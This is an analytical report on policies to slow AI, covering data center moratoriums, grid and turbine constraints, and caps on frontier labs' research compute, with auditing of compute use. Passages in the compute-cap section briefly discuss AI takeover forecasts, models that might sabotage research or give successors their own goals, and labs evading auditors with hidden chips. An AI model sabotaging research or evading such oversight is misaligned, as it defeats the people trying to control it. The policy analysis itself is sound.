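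The plant allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware). In October the federal Justice Department asked the court to declare that it could end the NAACP's case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). By 1 November the judge had refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Even if xAI loses, it has already gained the months it wanted by using the turbines.

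### Turbines, transformers and queues

Not every developer can copy xAI, because turbines are scarce too. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW, or four years of production at the 20 GW a year it planned to make from mid-2026. In 2025, large transformers, which connect a site or a power plant to the high-voltage grid, took about two and a half years to arrive, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

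Large turbines have only three main makers, but restricting their supply would still leave data centers able to run on smaller turbines, piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries, which many other companies make. Utilities need large turbines as well, so a cap on total output would raise power prices and keep old coal plants open. A ban on selling large turbines to data centers would be more precise, though a developer could avoid it by buying power from a separate company that owned the plant.

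The longest waits are for grid connections. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility serving the world's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, said that large sites might wait up to seven years. In Great Britain, the queue of customers waiting to connect grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, according to Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator. That is more than twice the country's peak demand. Much of the queued demand will never appear, because developers apply in several places and build wherever they get an answer first.

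American regulators have begun to charge for speculative applications. Ohio requires new data centers served by the utility AEP to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. After the rule, AEP's queue there fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. A 2025 Texas law makes customers of 75 MW or more pay for grid studies and disclose duplicate applications in the state. It also lets the grid operator disconnect new customers of that size in an emergency.

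US federal agencies are trying to shorten the wait. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW. In December the commission ordered PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, to make it easier for data centers to connect next to power plants.

### Household bills and other users

Whether data centers raise other people's bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. When there is plenty, a big new customer helps pay the grid's fixed costs, which can make power cheaper for everyone. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American states where demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 generally saw smaller price increases. Once the spare capacity is gone, serving another big customer requires building more, which can raise everyone's bills.

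PJM has reached that point. It holds auctions to pay power plants for being available, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for the year starting in June 2025 to demand from data centers. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. Stricter limits on new connections would have kept some of this cost off customers' bills.

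AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans* reports that the Irish government ordered emergency gas generators at an estimated cost of €1 billion, and that grid upgrades added an average of about €100 to each household's bills in 2024. Not all of those upgrades were for data centers. The Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres* reports that the CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, has denied that households bear a disproportionate share of the costs. The CRU is reviewing network charges.

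Data center developers have also shut out other users, including new housing, by booking grid capacity years ahead, according to AlgorithmWatch. Amazon dropped plans for a server recycling plant in Dublin that would have employed hundreds of people because it couldn't secure power. Limiting data centers would help such users if the grid operator reserved the capacity for them. Ireland's limits also reduce employment. KPMG counted about 11,000 jobs connected with data center construction in 2024 and expects none by 2030 if EirGrid signs no new contracts.

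### The grid as a brake on AI

Control over grid connections is highly concentrated within a single country, and limits on them are easy to enforce. EirGrid needed no inspectors to stop a data center from drawing 50 MW, because it could decline to connect it. Such limits are a weak way to slow AI worldwide, because hundreds of other utilities can connect a data center that one refuses.

A government that wanted to slow AI by limiting grid connections would also have to stop developers from generating their own power. Turbines are easy to find. For example, the news organisation Floodlight filmed xAI's from a drone with a thermal camera. Proving a violation and shutting the turbines down takes much longer, and local regulators may prefer the investment to enforcing the rules.

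The limits also take effect slowly. Data centers' electricity use in Dublin was still growing by 10% a year four years after the rule, because of contracts signed before it. Rationing power to sites already running would work faster, but it would also affect computers that have nothing to do with AI, such as those that run hospital records.

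## Data centers: moratoriums from Singapore to Congress

A developer that can't get a grid connection may be able to run its own turbines, but one that can't get permission to build has to go elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, hundreds of American towns and counties now restrict them, and two bills in the US Congress would halt their construction nationwide. Singapore, like Dublin, was worried about resources, while the sponsors of the American bills also want to slow AI.

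### Singapore's pause

Singapore has little land and few sources of renewable energy. DCD's *After the moratorium how Singapore plans to stay in data center race* (2022) reports that solar panels on every suitable roof and reservoir would meet only about 4% of its current electricity demand by 2030. Data centers used 7% of its electricity in 2020, and new ones were getting bigger. Over five years the government had approved 14 on state industrial land, with a total capacity of 768 MW, up from 12 totalling 307 MW in the previous five years. EDB, the government's economic development agency, cited data centers' use of land, water and energy and their carbon emissions.

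The government told the industry about the pause in 2019 but didn't confirm it publicly until the end of 2020. As in Dublin, projects that already had approval went ahead. Facebook had announced a 150 MW building in September 2018, a few months before the pause, and DCD suspects that the company hurried the announcement to get ahead of it.

At the earlier rate of about 154 MW a year, Singapore would have approved about 610 MW between mid-2019 and mid-2023. It awarded about 80 MW, roughly 530 MW less. The true shortfall may be larger, since the size of new projects was still rising.

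Much of the building moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. When the pause stopped Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company, from expanding at home, it sped up its plans in Malaysia and in late 2021 announced a 100 MW campus in Johor. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021. By 2024 the market researcher DC Byte counted well over 1,000 MW, most of it planned or under construction. Cheap land and the AI boom would have brought some of this anyway, but Johor has more than replaced the capacity Singapore turned away. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips there that they can't import.

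Singapore announced the end of the pause in January 2022 and began taking applications in July. It offered only 60 MW at first, in projects of 10 to 30 MW. Applicants had to achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or less, meaning at most 0.3 watts for cooling and other overheads for each watt that reaches the computers. They also had to show some innovation in efficiency and explain how they would help the economy. EDB (2023) announced four winners a year later, including Equinix and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore announces data center capacity allocation call* (2026). A second round offered 200 MW, plus more for developers who use green energy, and accepted applications until March 2026, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*.

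The government therefore achieved its goal of fewer and more efficient data centers on its own territory. Very little of the lost capacity would have trained advanced AI, and developers could replace it at sites less than an hour's drive away.

### What the bill in Congress would stop

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site that meets either of two tests:

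- Its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill doesn't define the phrase and sets no minimum size.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

The first test stops developers from splitting a large site into small ones. The second would also cover some non-AI computers, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather research.

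From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading of these sites could not "commence or proceed", so companies would have to stop work on half-finished buildings, which neither Singapore nor Dublin required. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old chips with new ones would probably be illegal. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40% more work per watt each year. At that rate, an owner who replaced four-year-old chips with new ones could otherwise nearly quadruple a site's compute without drawing more power.

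The ban has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that do all of the following:

- require the federal government to approve AI products before their release
- prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities they affect

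One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Most of these conditions concern who gains from AI and who pays for it. If Congress settled them quickly, the moratorium would end quickly, however capable AI had become, but if Congress were divided, it could last a decade. Congress could also repeal the moratorium.

To keep the industry from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips, servers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so at first the ban would apply to allies as well as China. It would also cover resale between foreign buyers. But TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so the ban's reach would depend on how far the Commerce Department extended its existing claims of authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

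The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas, and refuse future permits to companies that broke the rules. The bill sets no fines.

### Its chances

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. Its cosponsors include Jim McGovern, Rashida Tlaib and Terri Sewell (U.S. House, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In late August it was still in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9442*, 2026).

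The idea had gained a more powerful supporter in late June, when Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a federal pause. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not endorsed it.

Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. On 17 November, a group of current and newly elected House members called for a national moratorium at an event held by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes McGovern accusing the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, pollution and the strain on the grid. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides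 how bills reach the House floor. He and Pallone would normally become committee chairmen in January.

Brett Guthrie, the Republican who now chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump has signed orders to speed up data center construction and would presumably veto a ban, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A federal moratorium is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless the politics change a great deal.

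### Five hundred local bans

By August 2026, more than 500 state and local jurisdictions in the US had banned or restricted new data centers without waiting for Congress, according to a count by The Information cited in The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*. More than 150 local bans passed in July. The news site Heatmap counted over 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states. Many of these laws only set rules on noise, water or distance from houses, which developers can design around.

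The bans themselves vary widely. The local examples below come from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

| Place | What it did in 2026 | How long |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Froze environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | One year from July |
| Texas | Told agencies to halt approvals while they audit power and water demand | No end date |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | Stopped new construction while it writes rules | 18 months |
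| Superior, Wisconsin | Banned data centers after Google proposed one in a neighbouring Minnesota town | One year |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Banned them before anyone had proposed one | Six months |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Banned them because water is short | Through 2031 |

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. Its legislature had passed a bill in June with a stricter threshold of 20 MW, according to North Dakota Legislature (2026), but Governor Kathy Hochul's order uses 50 MW. Maine would have been first, but its governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, as Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports. Legislators have introduced moratorium bills in about 15 states.

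Counts of affected projects depend on whether they include delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The research firm Relae counts only projects that opposition stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter, with $64 billion of planned investment, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, presumably an error for $271 billion.

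Relae's total of $64 billion would pay for at most 1.3 GW at Huang's figure of $50 billion or more per gigawatt, assuming the total includes the chips. A developer that loses one site may also find another among America's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns.

In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found about 21 GW of planned data centers in places with moratoriums, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be late. For the others, the ban usually didn't cover the site, came after the developer already had its permit, or would expire before construction was due to start. SemiAnalysis left out the pause in Texas, which could matter more because the state is a large market. The firm expects 38 GW of data centers to open in 2027,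 so the local bans threaten about 6% of a year's growth.

### How soon a ban would bite

A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so a ban on new projects would have almost no effect on compute for the first year. Developers would hurry to break ground before it took effect, as Facebook may have done in Singapore. A ban could still block much of the planned capacity, since JPMorgan estimated this summer that construction had not begun on 60% of the capacity planned for 2027.

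A ban that also stopped work under way, like S. 4214, would begin to cut compute within weeks. The earlier example gives a rough idea of the size. The industry owns 63 units of chips. Over the next year it would buy 64 more and retire one, which would double its total to 126. Suppose American sites would have taken three quarters of the new chips, which is about their share of the AI supercomputing power that Epoch AI counted in 2025. After one year, and assuming as before that algorithms improve sixfold a year, the delays would be:

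| Measure | Compute lost | Delay if better methods depend on compute | Delay if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's local bans, with the 2.3 GW not replaced | 3% | 2 weeks | 5 days |
| National ban on new projects only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| National halt, with half the displaced chips going abroad | 19% | 4 months | 1 month |
| National halt and an effective export ban | 51% | 12 months | 3 months |

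The last row is nearly the same as a worldwide ban on new chips, because the export ban would leave new chips with nowhere to go. Its estimate is probably too high, since some chips would escape the export rules and Huawei would sell all it could make.

Existing data centers would keep running, so laboratories could move chips from customers to research, as they could under a cap on chip output. Even under the strictest ban, this would make up for almost all of the loss in the first year, but it would not be enough in the second. A halt of only a year might therefore raise the price of AI services sharply without delaying better models much.

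How quickly construction could move abroad is harder to judge. Singapore's developers needed only a few hundred megawatts, which Johor could provide, but American developers would need tens of gigawatts. The 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is to be a tenant, is one of the largest outside the United States, yet it would hold only about an eighth of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027 alone. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf states could take more, but they have their own queues for power and equipment. Less than half of the displaced chips might be installed abroad within one year, though probably far more would be within three.

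A ban would also add less delay if the buildings were going to be late anyway. Goldman Sachs thinks developers will miss their deadlines for roughly half of the AI capacity planned through 2028, according to The Next Web. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace the claim in their title to a Bloomberg article that other outlets exaggerated, and recommend checking each project's filings instead.

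### What a halt would cost

AI spending has accounted for an unusually large share of recent American growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

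His figure also doesn't subtract imports. GDP measures what a country produces, and much of the money spent on servers goes to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four big hyperscalers spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is about $380 billion at an annual rate, or 1.2% of a $32 trillion economy. The direct contribution to American growth must be well below 1.2 percentage points, since part of the money pays for imports or sites abroad.

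Construction accounts for a small part of what a moratorium would cost. The Census Bureau put spending on data center buildings at about $40 billion a year in mid-2025, barely 0.1% of GDP. Spending will have risen since, and electricians and steelworkers could move to other projects, though this would take time. Equipment makers would lose more. Nvidia is earning profit at a rate of about $260 billion a year, and it would lose most of that if American customers had nowhere to put new chips and it couldn't export them either. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We've seen the data center hysterics before* warns of hundreds of billions of dollars in lost investment and hundreds of thousands of lost jobs. The investment figure is plausible, but companies could spend that money on other things.

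Stopping unfinished projects would waste money more directly. If developers have started 40% of the 38 GW due in 2027, about 15 GW is under construction. Buildings and electrical equipment cost about $15 billion per gigawatt. If developers have spent half of that so far, they have $114 billion tied up in unfinished sites, and at 8% interest a year's halt would cost them $9 billion. They would probably sue for compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. An open-ended ban that stopped approved work would be harder to defend.

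A halt would also leave AI's customers competing for a fixed amount of capacity.

### The arguments over a ban

Critics of moratoriums make two objections that don't fit together well. The Washington Examiner piece warns that stopping construction would end the AI boom. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, compares the politicians behind the bans to Adam Smith's "man of system", who thinks he can arrange people like chess pieces even though they have a will of their own. Developers' move to Johor is a good example. A local ban eliminates local jobs without slowing AI, because the industry can move elsewhere. If Washington could enforce the export ban in S. 4214, the industry couldn't move, and the bill would slow AI at a very high economic cost.

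In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Turner Lee and West (2026) argue that governments should hold the companies accountable rather than pause construction. A ban on new data centers doesn't address what the companies do with the computers they already have. IFP, which would rather limit dangerous automated research, counts such bans among the "draconian" measures that a well-prepared government could avoid.

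Supporters can reply that a ban on construction is easier to enforce than a limit on research. A site that takes over a year to build and draws as much power as a city is visible from a road or a satellite, and a county inspector can tell whether work has stopped without understanding the software inside. This argument is weaker for upgrades to existing sites, which happen indoors, though Nvidia and a few other suppliers would have records of where new chips went.

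They can also point to public opinion. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area. Campaigners put 17 measures about data centers on ballots during the 2026 election cycle, and council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats after approving a data center. But people can oppose a data center nearby without wanting slower AI, and many of them would accept one elsewhere. Data Center Watch found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

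The bill could also work as leverage, since the companies would have a strong incentive to press Congress for the laws that would let them build again. The threat of a ban may be more effective leverage than the ban itself, because once construction had stopped, the companies could keep using the chips they already had while they waited for a friendlier Congress to repeal the ban.

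## Research compute: capping what labs spend on better models

A cap on research compute would let a laboratory own as many chips as it could pay for but use only a small share of them to develop better models. The rest would serve customers, support safety research or sit idle. A halt on construction, by contrast, would not limit how laboratories use the chips they already have.

Most of Anthropic's compute now goes to research. Its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company estimated less than a third of it went to serving customers. Its spending is also rising fast. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433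 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year.

### Log, classify, publish, verify

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had published one answer the day before. Most of their plan is about finding out how laboratories use their chips, which outsiders can't currently tell.

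The laboratory begins by logging everything its chips do. Each entry records how many chip-hours a job used, what type of chip it ran on, and who started it. Entries for research jobs also point to the code and data. AI agents now launch many jobs, so the log also records which agent launched a job and any jobs that followed from it. For customers' requests, the log records the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange will later be used for training.

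Next, the lab converts all the hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that could make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experimenting with algorithms, producing or filtering training data, training models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The lab also estimates how many chips are idle because they are spare, broken or not yet switched on.

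The laboratory then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. The report also describes about 30 projects that the laboratory did not count as capabilities work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute for this supposedly non-capabilities work were really going into better models, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. The sample helps only if readers can recognise such a project from its description, so an outside auditor also checks the report.

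Larsen and Dean would first put these reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, already requires. They want the reports to move soon to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where a false statement could bring serious penalties.

Once outsiders can trust the split, a government or the companies themselves can change it. The proposal illustrates this with two invented laboratories:

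| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that could improve models | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the exchanges later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other exchanges | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so pacing cuts capabilities compute from 66% to 20%. Every other use except idle time grows about 2.7-fold. Customers gain the most compute because they already used most of the remainder.

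The example's unpaced split looks realistic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate for one week. If research took about 70% of the company's chips, safety work used about 4% of the total, as in the example.

A government could instead limit only the large training runs that produce finished models. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this would leave a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods they can't yet use and capabilities jump when the government next approves a run. China might also steal the unused methods. A cap on all research compute would also slow the search for better methods.

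### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a year's delay, though they call the figure rough. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

Their group makes its forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. ronbodkin (2026) built a variant, described in *AI Takeoff*, in which compute grows by a fixed factor of about 2.8 each year. The AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments to run, improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. On a bell curve, that is the difference between an average person and the best of about 700. With these assumptions, AI surpasses top human experts at nearly all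 mental work around the middle of 2027.

ronbodkin divides taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which AI can practise because it gets a clear answer. The other is judging whether a better test score means anything in the real world. If AI learns the second skill only a sixth as fast, the milestone moves to February 2029. This one assumption changes the forecast by 20 months, which is more than the cap is supposed to achieve.

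The length of the delay may be more reliable than the date, because a simpler calculation gives a similar result. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of compute divides it by 4.4. If total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does, the laboratory's research compute returns to its earlier level after about 13 months. At OpenAI's threefold growth, it takes 16 months.

Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. If 66% of that goes to research, capping research at 15% of compute spending would cut its research budget from about $26 billion to $6 billion, roughly its level in the summer of 2025.

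The capped lab stays 13 to 16 months behind if better methods depend entirely on compute, but only about six months behind if they don't. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is towards the upper end of this range, which makes sense if AI will soon do much of the research, because the AIs doing that research would also have to run on the lab's capped compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation that makes this clearer:

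software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a cap cuts compute to 23% of its former level and people do all the labour, progress slows to 51% of its former speed. If AI agents do all the labour and the cap also cuts the compute they run on, progress slows to 23%. The cap therefore becomes more effective as laboratories automate. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research compute in July, so the 51% figure is probably closer for now.

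In his article, Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He thinks the share is below half, because Anthropic would also have given its researchers more compute to keep up with their new tools. If he is right, a compute cap would act directly on one of the main causes of the speedup.

Barnett's history of AI techniques suggests a smaller effect, because many of the techniques took very little compute to develop. A lab with $6 billion a year for research could easily afford every experiment he lists. The cap would force researchers to choose among experiments without ruling out any particular discovery, and they would presumably drop the least promising experiments first.

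### Why the cap would have to tighten

A fixed percentage produces a fixed delay. Research compute falls sharply when the cap begins and then grows as fast as it did before, because the laboratory keeps buying chips. To stop it growing, a regulator would have to lower the cap continually:

| Time since the cap began | Cap needed if total compute grows fourfold a year | Cap needed if it grows threefold |
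|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 15% |
| 6 months | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 1 year | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 2 years | 0.9% | 1.7% |

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes limiting the total amount of research compute instead, with a tax below the limit that rises as a laboratory uses more. A fixed total would not need tightening, and new chips would go to customers automatically. It would also treat companies differently. Under a percentage cap, a laboratory with twice as many chips keeps twice as much research compute, so the largest company stays ahead. If every laboratory had the same fixed limit, the smaller ones could catch up. Some of them might even do more research than before, until they reached it.

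Another weakness of a fixed percentage is that most of the extra time would come while AI was still relatively weak, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, points out. The paper favors having more of that time later, when the risks are greater and AI can do more of the safety research. IFP's conditional version partly avoids this problem, since it would move compute only after automated research had passed a danger threshold.

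If the cap were lifted all at once, research compute would increase 4.4-fold, and the laboratory could immediately train the larger models it had been putting off. Its only remaining disadvantage would be the discoveries it had missed under the cap. A government that wanted to end the policy safely would have to raise the cap in steps.

### What counts as improving a model

The hardest part of the proposal is defining the work that the cap limits, because much AI research improves safety and ability together. Training a model to notice and report its own mistakes is safety research, but it may also make the model a better programmer. Making a model cheaper to run helps customers, but it also lets the laboratory run more automated researchers on the same chips.

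Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Limiting the work it covers must slow AI progress substantially. The limit must still do so when companies relabel or rearrange their projects to escape it. And the definition must be simple enough that reasonable experts usually agree on how to apply it, even when they disagree about how useful a project is.

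Counting everything an AI company does would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield reject that definition because they want companies to have compute for safety research, and because they think outside access to models spreads power and information about what AI can do. They therefore exclude service to customers, narrow safety research and narrow product development. If auditors found the last two exclusions too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both and count that work as capabilities.

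They count doubtful cases, because they consider wrongly including a harmless project less serious than missing one that speeds up AI. They ignore work that uses little compute, since it can't make much difference to the total. This makes auditing much easier, but Barnett's low-compute techniques would go uncounted.

Counting doubtful cases as capabilities work hurts safety researchers. Under a 15% cap, a safety project that counts as capabilities work has to compete for chips with the next model, and it will often lose. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) raise the same concern about laws that apply above a compute threshold. They want accounting standards that are hard to game and consistent between companies, but that don't discourage developers from reducing risks. A strict definition of capabilities work makes a cap harder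 to game but discourages some of the work that reduces risks.

### How wrong the reports could be

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a cap gives companies a strong reason to misreport. Executives might deceive the auditor, employees might hide work from executives, and honest staff will sometimes misclassify projects. Larsen and Dean think more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. Legal liability should also help, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure the reports they sign are true.

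If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a laboratory reporting 15% might really be using 21%. At fourfold growth, the cap would then delay it by about 10 months instead of 13, a loss of roughly a quarter. That would be acceptable, but the error matters more as the cap gets tighter. A regulator trying to keep research compute flat would lower the cap to 6% within eight to ten months. Below that, the possible error exceeds the cap itself, and the regulator can learn little from the laboratory's report about whether it is complying.

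### Minimum shares and older models

The AI Futures Project's August proposals would limit the compute spent on better models by requiring companies to use it for other purposes. The simplest would make companies use all their compute for customers, which amounts to a pause in training. The group suggested this only as a stopgap. A more lasting version would set minimums, for example 70% of compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish, leaving 5% that could go to better models.

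Requiring companies to publish the work they do with the safety share reduces the need to define safety research. A company that used the share to improve its own models would pay the full cost and then give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

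Companies wouldn't want to use their best methods in experiments they had to publish, and they might then learn little from the safety research about their most advanced models. The group would therefore let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. Companies would also promise not to train on customers' data or buy data that other AI systems had generated.

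The minimums leave 5% of chips for everything else, but the example laboratory has 7% idle and uses 4% to watch for misuse. A regulator would have to exclude both from the total or set lower minimums.

When the group modelled the plan, it assumed that published safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, bringing the effective share to 10%. By the same arithmetic as before, going from 66% to 10% would set a laboratory back 16 to 21 months. That is only three to five months more than under a 15% cap, though safety research gets a much larger share.

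*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. A laboratory divides its chips among the three uses, and a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. When the chance is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. Also cutting capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

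If Gan is right, laboratories could get most of the safety benefit without slowing down. The result depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows. It also leaves out other reasons to want time, such as giving legislators a chance to act. Larsen and Dean's proposal puts more weight on time, since their paced split gives most of the freed compute to customers.

Another of the August variants would bar companies from using an AI model for research until nine months after it finished training. A model capable of sabotaging research, or of giving the next model its own goals, would then be unable to do so during those nine months. The public would probably also see each model before it worked on its successors.

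The rule slows progress more when AI is improving faster. If a new generation of AI arrives every nine months and each doubles the amount of research labour, Tadepalli's equation implies that a laboratory limited to the older generation makes progress 32% more slowly. If each generation multiplies labour by ten, progress slows by 72%. The group sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming should expect the rule to slow progress only slightly.

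Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers delaying the internal use of new models to moving compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, judge a compute cap about as good as a delay or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay has more effect later, but if one is much easier to get adopted, they think people should push for that one.

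Amodei's November essay includes a milder age limit, under which a much stronger model could not help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it as a speed limit meant to prevent full self-improvement. Like the nine-month rule, it would require auditors to account for a laboratory's compute. Lifland points out that a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on chips the auditors didn't know about.

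### Five companies, and the chips they don't use

A cap would need to cover only a few companies at first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, which train nearly all of the most capable American models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half.

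Anyone else can rent the other half. A company outside the rule could hire researchers from the capped laboratories and lease chips from a neocloud, so the rule would have to apply to any developer approaching the frontier. Such a company would still need time and a great deal of money to catch up, so little research would probably escape the cap for a year, about as long as the authors expect it to be useful.

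Auditing would cost little by the industry's standards. If each of the five companies had 50 resident auditors, at $500,000 a year per auditor including equipment, the total would be $125 million a year, or about 0.3% of what Anthropic alone now spends on compute. If the cap delayed progress by 10 months after accounting for leakage, enforcement would cost about $12 million per month of delay.

Finding auditors could be harder than paying them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This matters less for a compute cap than for rules about how dangerous a model is, because auditors can count chip-hours without testing the model. But deciding what the chip-hours were for requires people who understand the research, and most of them work for the labs.

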